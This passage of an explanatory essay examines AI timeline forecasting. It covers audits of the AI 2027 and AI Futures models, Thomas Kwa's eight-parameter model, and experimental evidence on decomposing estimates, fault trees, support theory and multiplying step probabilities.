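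He kept two other arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so such an AI could exist only if the horizon grew faster than that. The second is that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Workers reuse these skills throughout a long project, so an AI should need to learn less to get from 1,000 years to 2,000 than from one minute to two. Neither argument persuaded titotal. A human programmer with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount, so matching one at every length is an extreme requirement. AI systems also learn from examples, which are much more plentiful for short tasks than for long ones.

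Even if the argument from infinite horizons is right, it only shows that growth must eventually outrun an exponential, not when this happens or what α is. Lifland later estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied an α of about 7% between horizons of hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. A curve with a single α can't match both. He kept the single-α curve for the next model, with a median α of 8%, because he found no better function that was equally simple.

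titotal's broader complaint was that the model had far too many adjustable numbers for eleven data points, and that a complicated model with little data is often worse than a simple one. Lifland agreed that simplicity is valuable. But he thought it better to guess at something that might change the date a great deal than to leave it out for want of data. If he left it out, he would still believe in it, and he would have to adjust the final date by intuition, which is less transparent. Leaving α out also isn't neutral, because a model without it assumes that doublings never get any faster on their own.

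One reader objected that if a result is very sensitive to a few numbers and the modeller picks ones that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland replied that he had tried not to adjust the inputs to suit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. Putting a guess into an equation does not make it evidence, but writing down the 10% let titotal work out what it implied.

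### Running the model backwards

A timeline model can also be run backwards to check whether its equations fit the past. titotal did this with the part of the model that represents AI's help with research. The modeled research speed for 2022 was about 0.6 of the normal rate, which would mean that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. If 1 stands for research without any AI, a value below 1 also makes no sense, because it would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down.

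titotal concluded that the equation was badly chosen. When Lifland looked into it, he found that the code did not do what he had intended. It raised the speed of algorithmic research from 1.1 to 8.5 by equal percentages, so that halfway to the superhuman coder the speed was the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. He had meant to do this with the excess over 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway, the excess should have been √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, giving a speed of 1.87. This version can never fall below 1, however far back it runs.

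Lifland and Kokotajlo tested the corrected equation by running it backwards. Before doing so, they collected estimates from six people, including themselves, of how much past AI systems had sped up research. The equation's results came reasonably close to these estimates. The correction also made the shrinking-doublings curve fit METR's older data much better. They attributed the better fit largely to luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it, and wrote that they would have found the error themselves if they had.

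Correcting this one mistake moved the model's median nine months later. In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo said they did not expect the criticisms to change their median significantly, but Lifland later amended the reply to say that the criticisms might. The group also paid a second critic, Peter Johnson, for finding problems. All the changes prompted by the two critics, along with a few small ones of Lifland's own, moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

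titotal concluded from this that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little empirical support, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive now and pays off over decades, is assuming something about AI even if they refuse to think about it. He added that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 was still high enough to plan for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought the exchange showed the process working as it should, because modellers get criticism this good by publishing wrong answers in detail.

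### The AI Futures Model

The group's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, has three stages, the first of which ends with the automated coder. This stage still uses METR's trend but measures progress in effective compute instead of months. Effective compute is the computing power a company uses for training, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a company doubles its chips and halves the computation its methods need for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. Each doubling of the time horizon requires a certain increase in effective compute, so the doublings take longer if a company's supply of chips grows more slowly.

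The model represents AI's help with research as a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but only as many as the company's chips allow. The experiments lead to more efficient software, which raises effective compute and lets AI do even more of the coding.

The second stage, from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, depends on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The third stage covers how AI improves itself from there to superintelligence. Better research taste speeds up progress, but further improvements become harder to find. In some simulations the first effect is stronger, and superintelligence arrives within months. In others self-improvement stalls, and further progress requires more computing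 power.

With every parameter at its median and each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model predicts one in December 2031. The group roughly broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
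| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and workforce | 1 year |
| A limit on how many experiments the company's computing power allows | 1 year |

The two years attributed to AI's help with research have several causes. One is that the old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of research and kept it there, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, that boost to growth fades. The modellers wrote that they had not realised they were assuming a permanent boost.

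The rest of the two years comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The error in the code explains half of that reduction. The other half arises because even the speed-up calculation Lifland had intended was more optimistic than the new model.

The change in the last row of the table corrects an omission in the old model, which counted only labour as an input to software progress. In that model, AI that wrote code faster directly sped up research. But researchers still have to test their ideas by training and running AI models, and a company has a limited number of chips for this.

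The modellers concluded that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had. Their figures support this, since they attributed only 0.6 years of the five-year shift to a new measurement, the slower-than-expected growth of 80% time horizons. The shift is smaller, a little over three years, when measured from the old model's forecast with a constant doubling time, which was September 2028.

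All four changes made the date later, but corrections can also bring it forward. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the example of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of how AI speeds up its own development. Its estimate for transformative AI was around 2040, and correcting some badly wrong parameters moved this to around 2030.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarized its equations, found the model very complex. He was most concerned about the parameter that sets whether doublings get easier, the successor to α. Varying it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its effect depends on the other settings. When Kokotajlo switched to constant doublings and kept the rest of his values, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. When another user made the same change on the group's website,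 the predicted date was 2042.

In February 2026, Kwa published an alternative with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It leaves out time horizons altogether and forecasts f, the share of AI research work that AI can do. The first equation gives the rate at which software efficiency S improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^λ × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

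L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f reaches 90%, ten times as many people are available for each remaining task, and at 99% a hundred times as many. The exponent λ reduces this benefit, because a hundred researchers don't make progress a hundred times as fast as one. At λ = 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 2.6 times faster. The exponent ζ similarly reduces the benefit of more computing power. The higher β is, the harder further improvements become as software gets better.

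The second equation gives the share of work that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E)).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa thought that effective compute would have to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise f, the share of the work AI can do, from 50% to 73%. Further increases by the same factor bring f to 88%, 95%, 98% and just over 99%, but it never reaches 100%.

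A rough hand calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. If f starts in the middle of that range and v has a middle value, effective compute has to grow by a factor of about two million for f to reach 99%. Software efficiency was improving by a factor of 5 a year and computing power was growing by a factor of 2.6, so effective compute was growing by a factor of 13. At that rate, f reaches 99% in a little under six years, in the autumn of 2031. The simulation, which lets these rates change, gives a median in 2032. By 2035, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

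Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay the date: that AI never does all of the work, that its share does not grow through a mechanism like shrinking doublings, and that fast progress on some tasks can't make up for slow progress on others. He also made a simplification that brings the date forward. His model lets computing power make up for a shortage of labour without limit, so unlimited chips would mean unlimited progress even with a fixed number of people. Lifland had avoided this in the AI Futures Model because he found it implausible. Kwa answered that the ratio of labour to computing power would change only by a factor of 10 to 100 over the period, too little to affect the result much.

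Kwa's sensitivity analysis found that two parameters mattered. Stronger diminishing returns and slower automation both delay the date, but strong diminishing returns alone, with a β of 0.9, delay it only to 2034. Slower automation alone pushes it past 2036 only when its speed is close to the slowest value in his range. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

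That conclusion is stronger than the analysis can support. A sensitivity analysis varies the numbers within one set of equations, over ranges the modeller chose. The exception about hitting a wall also covers much of what a sceptic would expect, and no parameter in the model represents it. A member of the AI Futures Project said the model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would do 99% of the work before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's result.

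They also disagreed about whether coding uplift is a better basis for forecasting than time horizons. Kwa argued that uplift data could already rule out the latest dates. The AI Futures Project had estimated on its website that using AI at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.6 times as many software engineers, which in Kwa's model means that AI could do 37.5% of the work. He argued that if the share was at most 20% a year earlier, automation was rising too steeply for a date as late as 2049. The other side replied that the website's figure was out of date and should have been 1.8, and that nobody knew enough about uplift or its trend to draw that conclusion. Both sides agreed that the question needed better data, and that uplift might become the better measure by the end of 2026.

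The simpler model is easier to audit. Kwa built and described it in about 15 hours, and a reader can follow it from the inputs to the date with a calculator. It also shows that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require time horizons or shrinking doublings. But its agreement with the AI Futures Model is weak confirmation, because the two models are not independent. Kwa took the general form from the AI Futures Model and chose the inputs by looking at other timeline models and asking colleagues. He also could not test the model against past data, because AI did so little research work before 2025.

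The simplicity of Kwa's model has another drawback. The AI Futures Model's dates range over 21 years, depending on whether doublings get easier. Kwa's model has a much narrower range, partly because it has no parameter for this. Removing an uncertain parameter makes a forecast look more certain without adding information about the future. Kwa argued that the uncertainty lies instead in whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as early ones, but his model assumes an answer to this too, by using the logistic function. The model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't forecast how fast AI would improve after taking over the research.

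### Four kinds of fault

These audits found four kinds of fault. A model has a wrong parameter if one of its numbers is inaccurate, and a wrong structure if its equations connect the quantities in the wrong way. It has a coding error if the program doesn't calculate what the modeller intended, and an omitted factor if it leaves out something that affects the date.

Outsiders can easily find out which parameters matter, but they need evidence to show that one is wrong. Kokotajlo examined a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, and found that it assumed transformative AI would need 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation to run than GPT-4. He could argue that this was far too high because he could compare it with GPT-4's costs. No such comparison exists for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs, so an outsider can only offer a different guess.

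Working through a model's equations often reveals a wrong structure, as when titotal solved for the date at which the model reaches infinity. The error is harder to see when the equations give sensible answers. Leaving out diminishing returns, for example, made the dates too early but did not produce obviously impossible values such as complex numbers.

Outsiders can often find the symptoms of a coding error, but they may need the modeller to identify it as one. titotal saw that research speed went below 1 and blamed the equation, because nothing in the published code indicated that Lifland had meant something else. Similarly, the caption of a graph that accompanied *AI 2027* said that each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the last, but titotal measured the curve and found that the doublings did not shrink by a constant percentage. Months later the group discovered that this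 was because the code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon.

Omitted factors are the hardest to find, since there is no line of code to check. titotal listed several candidates, including the supply of training data, regulation, economic growth and the number of talented researchers. Showing how much such factors would change the date takes a further model or a separate argument. Comparing models can reveal omissions. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired many of the choices in the April 2025 models, included computing power for experiments. Comparing the two sets of inputs would have shown that the April 2025 models left this factor out, an omission that changed the date by about a year. Such a comparison can only find factors that an earlier modeller thought of, and no audit can show that a list of factors is complete.

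An unaided judgement can contain versions of all four faults, but nobody can inspect it to find them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition that the automated coder was at most five years away conflicted with his model, and he thought the intuition was probably wrong. He could not check whether it allowed for diminishing returns or assumed that companies would always have enough chips for their experiments. Other people could dispute the reasons he gave, but not how he combined them into a date. The long list of known errors in timeline models is therefore no evidence that models make more errors than intuition does.

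An audit of a model also covers only part of what the forecaster believes. According to Kokotajlo, the group first set its scenario in 2027 because that was his median at the time, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the gap model. The finished models and some new evidence then moved his median to 2028, but the group kept the scenario in 2027, partly because rewriting it would have taken too long. titotal could check the 2025 code for errors, but could not check the reasoning that had first led Kokotajlo to 2027.

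## Experiments on breaking questions into parts and on missing parts

An audit can find mistakes in a timeline model, but it can't show whether the forecaster would have been more accurate by guessing the date directly. To compare the two methods, researchers need a question whose answer they already know, and they have to ask some people the whole question and others its parts. They have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with quantities from almanacs and fact books. Psychologists have also tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete.

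### Estimating in parts

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) tested decomposition, which means splitting a question into parts, estimating each separately and recombining the estimates. The participants were 151 business students at the University of Pennsylvania. One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. About half of the students, chosen at random, answered it directly. The others estimated the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of the film that was colour. These answers were then combined arithmetically into an estimate of the total.

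The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5. The true figure for film was 51 million packs. In three groups of students, the median direct answers to this question were off by factors of 21, 10 and 5. Breaking the question into parts reduced these factors to 2.1, 7.0 and 2.7.

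In 13 comparisons across five questions and three groups, the students who answered in parts did significantly better in nine and worse in only one. They also made fewer huge errors. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States had produced, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts. Direct answers to the easiest question, the number of American families, left almost no room for improvement because they were typically off by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4.

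The benefit varied widely, even for the same question. Decomposition cut the median error on the tobacco question almost fiftyfold in one group and by less than half in another. Each half of a group had only about 25 students, and the instructions and wording also differed between groups, so the results are much better evidence that decomposition helped than of how much it helped.

### When decomposition made estimates worse

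Nineteen years later, one of the same researchers reported less encouraging results. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that decomposition helps mainly when the answer is very uncertain and very large. People have little feel for very large numbers. For example, the 1975 article misprinted one answer, the number of postcards that schoolchildren sent to a radio contest, as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

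They first reexamined an experiment that MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic had published in 1988. For six large and uncertain quantities, such as the number of cigarettes, breaking the question into parts cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities on which people mostly agreed, such as the number of physicians, it raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

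Then they ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. The table gives the typical factor by which each group was off.

| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
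| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

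Decomposition helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. Among the large numbers, only the gains for area, car accidents and wheat were statistically significant. Among the small ones, the only significant loss was for immigrants from Argentina.

MacGregor and Armstrong could see why that loss happened. People's estimates of each part varied as widely as direct estimates of the total, so splitting the question replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. The parts also included the population of the United States, which participants typically got wrong by a factor of about two. For wheat, by contrast, people agreed more closely about the parts than about the total.

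Breaking questions into parts did little to reduce overconfidence. People who gave direct estimates expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who worked in parts expected 33%, but only 9% were. Answering so many small questions may have made the problem feel harder, which would explain their slightly lower confidence.

### The arithmetic of combined errors

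Whether decomposition helps depends on how large the errors in the parts are and whether they cancel. Suppose a direct guess is typically off by a factor of 10, and the forecaster can instead multiply three parts, each typically off by a factor of 3. If all three errors go in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is worse than the direct guess. If the errors are independent, some parts will usually be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Independent errors combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the result is typically off by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, which is better than the direct guess.

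More generally, suppose there are n parts, each typically off by a factor f, and the correlation between any two of their errors (on the logarithmic scale) is ρ. The typical error of the product is

f^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

Decomposition helps if this is smaller than F, the typical error of a direct guess. The table applies the formula to three parts and a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10.

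| Correlation between the errors | Error of the product if each part is off by 3 | Largest error per part at which decomposition still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 27 | 2.2 |

When each part is off by a factor of 3, the advantage disappears once the correlation between their errors passes about 0.23. Splitting a question further can also increase the overall error. If the errors are independent, four parts that are each off by a factor of 3 give a typical error of a factor of 9, and five give almost 12. A finer breakdown therefore helps only if the smaller questions are easier to answer.

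*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (MacGregor, 2001), a review of the method, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. For example, in a timeline model, someone who thinks that human-level AI is easy to build may choose both a short doubling time and a modest requirement for the milestone. If that view is wrong, both choices will make the date too early.

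Adding estimates of parts is safer than multiplying them, because the errors don't compound. If three gaps will each last 10 months and a forecaster estimates each at three times its true length, the total comes to 90 months instead of 30, a factor of 3 too high. Multiplying three estimates that are each three times too high gives a result that is a factor of 27 too high. If the forecaster overestimates some gaps and underestimates others, the errors in the sum partly cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong tested only multiplication, so their results are indirect evidence about forecasts that add up a list of gaps.

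### Probabilities and ranges

The experiments above mostly scored single numbers, while a timeline model has to produce a range of dates with probabilities. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for whole distributions. For each almanac quantity, participants gave five fractiles, which are values they thought the truth had a stated chance of falling below. One group gave fractiles for the quantity itself, another gave them for parts the experimenters had chosen, and participants in a third chose their own parts and how to combine them.

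Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's medians or on their calibration, but it did change the direction of their errors. People who estimated directly tended to go too low, and many true values lay above their 99th fractile, where only one in a hundred should. People who used either kind of decomposition tended to go too high, and many true values lay below their 1st fractile.

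The difficulty of the parts doesn't easily explain this result. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the experimenters gave participants the US population, and participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Parts that feel easier may still not produce a better estimate, because accuracy depends on how large the errors are and whether they go in the same direction. Because the bias reversed, a forecaster also can't assume that estimating from parts only reduces the bias of a direct estimate.

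Later work has supported another kind of breakdown. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Instead of giving the probability of A directly, a student could consider a related event B and give three probabilities, which the researchers combined using

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × (1 − P(B)).

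The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones on a quadratic score of the same type as the Brier score. They were also more reliable, meaning that students who took the test twice gave more similar answers.

This formula takes a weighted average, which limits how much an error in one part can change the result. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that the automated coder arrives by 2030 if governments do not slow AI down, and a 10% chance if they do. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 38%. If the chance of a slowdown should have been 40%, the overall probability falls to 34%, so an error of ten percentage points in one part changes the result by only four. Multiplying a long series of probabilities does not limit errors in this way.

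### From almanac questions to dates

The date of a one-off technological event differs from the quantities in these experiments in several ways, most of which make decomposition look less promising. Decomposition helped most when it let people avoid working with numbers in the millions and billions. The wait for an AI milestone is usually a few years or decades, which people can picture without help. The closest comparisons in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment are bank failures and immigrants from Argentina, the two quantities that were highly uncertain but not huge. Decomposition made estimates of both worse. However, two questions are limited evidence, and both breakdowns started from the US population, a number much larger than the answer.

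The participants also estimated facts that already existed, and they knew something about most of the parts. A student who has never thought about Polaroid film still has some idea of how large a family is. A timeline model has a few familiar parts, such as the rate at which time horizons have recently doubled. But nobody has comparable experience of the time horizon an AI needs before it can do all of a company's coding.

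But a very uncertain part does not always make the result equally uncertain. When the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the 80-fold difference between Lifland's and Jurkovic's required horizons moves the date by only 28 months. In the almanac questions, by contrast, the parts were multiplied together, so an error in one carried over in full to the answer. A modeller can use a sensitivity analysis to see how far each part moves the date, and compare this with how unsure they would be about the date without a model.

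Forecasters who build timeline models usually choose the parts themselves, whereas in the study by Armstrong and colleagues, two of the researchers and another professor chose them. This difference probably matters less. In a small additional test, 11 students who broke up two problems themselves did worse than 11 who received ready-made parts, but the differences were not significant. Henrion and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between breakdowns by participants and by experimenters. Timeline forecasters also spend far longer than the 15 minutes the Pennsylvania students had. The extra time might improve their estimates of the parts, but no experiment of this kind has measured by how much.

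### Noticing what a list leaves out

Decomposition can also fail because a part is missing. In the experiments on quantities, the list of parts was complete by design, because population, family size and the other numbers together determine how much film people used. A forecaster listing the obstacles to a new technology cannot be sure the list is complete. An experiment with car breakdowns tested how well people allow for causes missing from a list.

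Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram, called a fault tree, of the reasons a car might fail to start. Six of its seven main branches named types of cause: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine trouble, and vandalism or mischief. The seventh was "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches.

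Other participants saw the same diagram without three of the named branches. Removing a branch does not make that fault rarer, so its cases should have moved to "all other problems". Among non-mechanics, those with the full diagram put about 8% of cases under "all other problems" and another 39% in the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. A group whose diagram lacked these three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put only 14% there.

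Even that modest rise comes mostly from rescaling. Removing the three branches from the first group's answers and scaling the rest back up to 100% would give "all other problems" about 13%. The missing causes had almost no effect on people's judgements, even though drivers are familiar with problems such as a faulty ignition.

Experienced mechanics did better, but the share they gave to "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have. AI forecasters know a great deal about AI, but they can't draw on past cases the way a mechanic can with cars that won't start, because nobody has seen an AI company automate all its coding.

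The researchers compared people's answers with those of people who saw the full diagram, not with repair records. The results therefore show that people's answers depended on the diagram, but not which diagram led to better answers. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A list can therefore lead people to overestimate a cause as well as underestimate it.

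Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the underestimate. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes they aren't reminded of. The second is ambiguity about which branch a fault belongs to. People may count an ignition fault, for example, under a branch that is still on the diagram, such as the battery. The third is credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

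The explanations imply different remedies for a timeline model. If availability is the cause, searching harder for missing gaps or asking someone else to search would help, whereas ambiguity would call for clearer definitions. Misplaced trust is more of a danger for readers than for the modeller, because readers may take a published list of gaps as complete, while the modeller remembers drawing it up quickly.

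### Why naming a cause makes it seem more likely

Tversky and Koehler gave a more general account in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain strength of evidence for it in a person's mind, its support s. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then

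s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling A out as "A₁ or A₂" usually increases its support, because the description reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid. The separate supports of A₁ and A₂ can add up to even more. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the probability that a person's death was due to natural causes at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

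"All other problems" is an extreme case of an event that nobody has spelled out. Support theory predicts that people will give it too little weight compared with the causes on the list. The theory also suggests that naming some examples of what the category might contain before estimating its size would help correct this. A forecaster could do this for a catch-all row such as the one in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. But the theory gives no rule for when to stop adding examples. Each new one can raise the estimate, and a long enough list of possible delays could make a forecaster give them too much weight.

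Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, proposed another reason why the list matters. They argued that people start by dividing probability evenly among the listed categories, which would be reasonable if they knew nothing, and then adjust too little for what they do know. The answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found that it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis were still prone to it.

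Partition dependence could directly affect a forecast of dates. Suppose a survey asks when the automated coder will arrive and offers the answers 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and "after 2030". Splitting the probability evenly among these answers puts 80% of it before 2031. If the answers are instead "by 2030", the 2030s, the 2040s, the 2050s and "later", an even split puts only 20% before 2031. A respondent who believes the chance of arrival before 2031 is 40%, but whose answer gives 30% weight to the even split and 70% to that belief, would answer 52% in the first survey and 34% in the second.

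According to support theory, forecasters underestimate the catch-all because its contents are vague, whereas under partition dependence their estimates move towards an equal share, whatever it contains. Lifland had seven rows, so an equal share would be about 14%, and his catch-all was 13% of his total. This may be a coincidence, since his other rows were far from equal and he estimated months instead of dividing up a fixed total. A forecaster can reduce the risk by estimating the catch-all more than once, grouping the named gaps differently each time, and checking whether the estimate changes.

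### Sums of delays and products of steps

How an oversight affects a forecast depends on how the model combines its parts. If the model adds up the times needed to close a list of gaps, forgetting a gap makes the total too short, because no gap can take less than zero time. The total can also be too long if the forecaster misses a shortcut that closes two gaps at once. If the model multiplies the probabilities of required steps, forgetting a step makes the product too high, because no probability can exceed 1. Overlooking another way to succeed makes it too low.

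In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that all had to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each on the condition that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The contest defined artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks, at human cost or less. This is much harder to achieve than automating a company's coding, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to include physical work and to require that AI already be in use on a large scale.

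| Required step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
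| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that their result was much lower than their own intuition. They also acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, and ten at 80% give about 11%.

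Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver, a statistical election forecaster, listed six hurdles and gave Trump about a 50% chance of clearing each, for a total of roughly 2%. Trump won. One surprise can't show that such products are generally too low, but Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect them to be. People don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough to account for the earlier steps having succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps lowers the product even when the steps are nearly certain.

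Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can greatly understate the chance that all of them succeed if the later probabilities aren't updated for earlier successes. Suppose AI progress takes ten steps and is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if progress is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Before anything has happened, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. But success at the first step is evidence that progress is easy, so it raises the chance of the second to 75%, and success there raises the chance of the third to 84%. The probability that all ten succeed is about 17%, almost thirty times the simple product.

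Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had made this correction. For example, they expected a world on the way to such AI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, so they had raised the probability of that step. They also thought that earlier success would make some steps less likely, because a country might start a war if a rival's AI was about to ruin its military and economic position, and frightened voters might demand regulation.

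Their steps for cost and production are a useful test, because both depend on how much computing power the AI needs. They thought production would be easy if it took 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it took a billion. If an hour of AI work already costs less than $25, the AI probably doesn't need much computing power, so production should be fairly likely, and a critic could argue for a probability higher than their 46%. But even if production were certain, the product of all the steps' probabilities would only rise from 0.4% to 0.9%.

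They also argued that they hadn't overlooked other routes, because their steps were general enough that almost any form of AI would have to pass through them. Some of their probabilities already allow for setbacks that wouldn't delay AI past 2043. For example, they put the chance of a severe depression by 2043 at about 10% and assumed that only half of such depressions would delay AI past that date, which gives the 5% risk in the table. The requirement that AI learn faster than people is easier to challenge, because a company could train one system over several years and then copy it as often as it liked, which nobody can do with a human expert.

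The error from missing alternatives grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance of success, and each failure has a 25% chance of being worked around, the real probability per step is 70%, and the product rises from 0.6% to 2.8%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may also have missed required steps, such as customers being willing to hand their work over to AI, which would make their 0.4% estimate too high.

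Yudkowsky's point about near-certain steps explains little of their result. Someone who never gives any step more than 95% can't give a ten-step plan more than a 60% chance, or a twenty-step plan more than 36%, however safe the steps are. But ruling out all five derailments in the table would raise the product to only 1.1%. Most of the doubt comes from the five technical steps, especially the 16% for cost. Kokotajlo's objection to Sanders's assumptions about computing power therefore matters more than the number of steps, although making the cost step certain would raise the product to only 2.5%.

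Support theory also applies to the derailments. Together, the five probabilities imply a 62% chance that regulation, AI itself, war, a pandemic or a depression delays AI past 2043. If somebody had asked only for the chance that "something derails progress", the answer would probably have been lower. Listing the dangers separately may have corrected for ones that people forget, or it may have made each seem too likely. The experiments give reason to expect the two answers to differ in this way, but they can't show which is closer to the truth.

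There is also a good argument for multiplying, since some outcomes require many things to go right and unaided judgement handles such combinations badly. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people thought a woman was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. A forecaster who imagines a detailed path to advanced AI can make the same mistake, because each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely. Writing down the steps makes the forecaster consider how each could fail.

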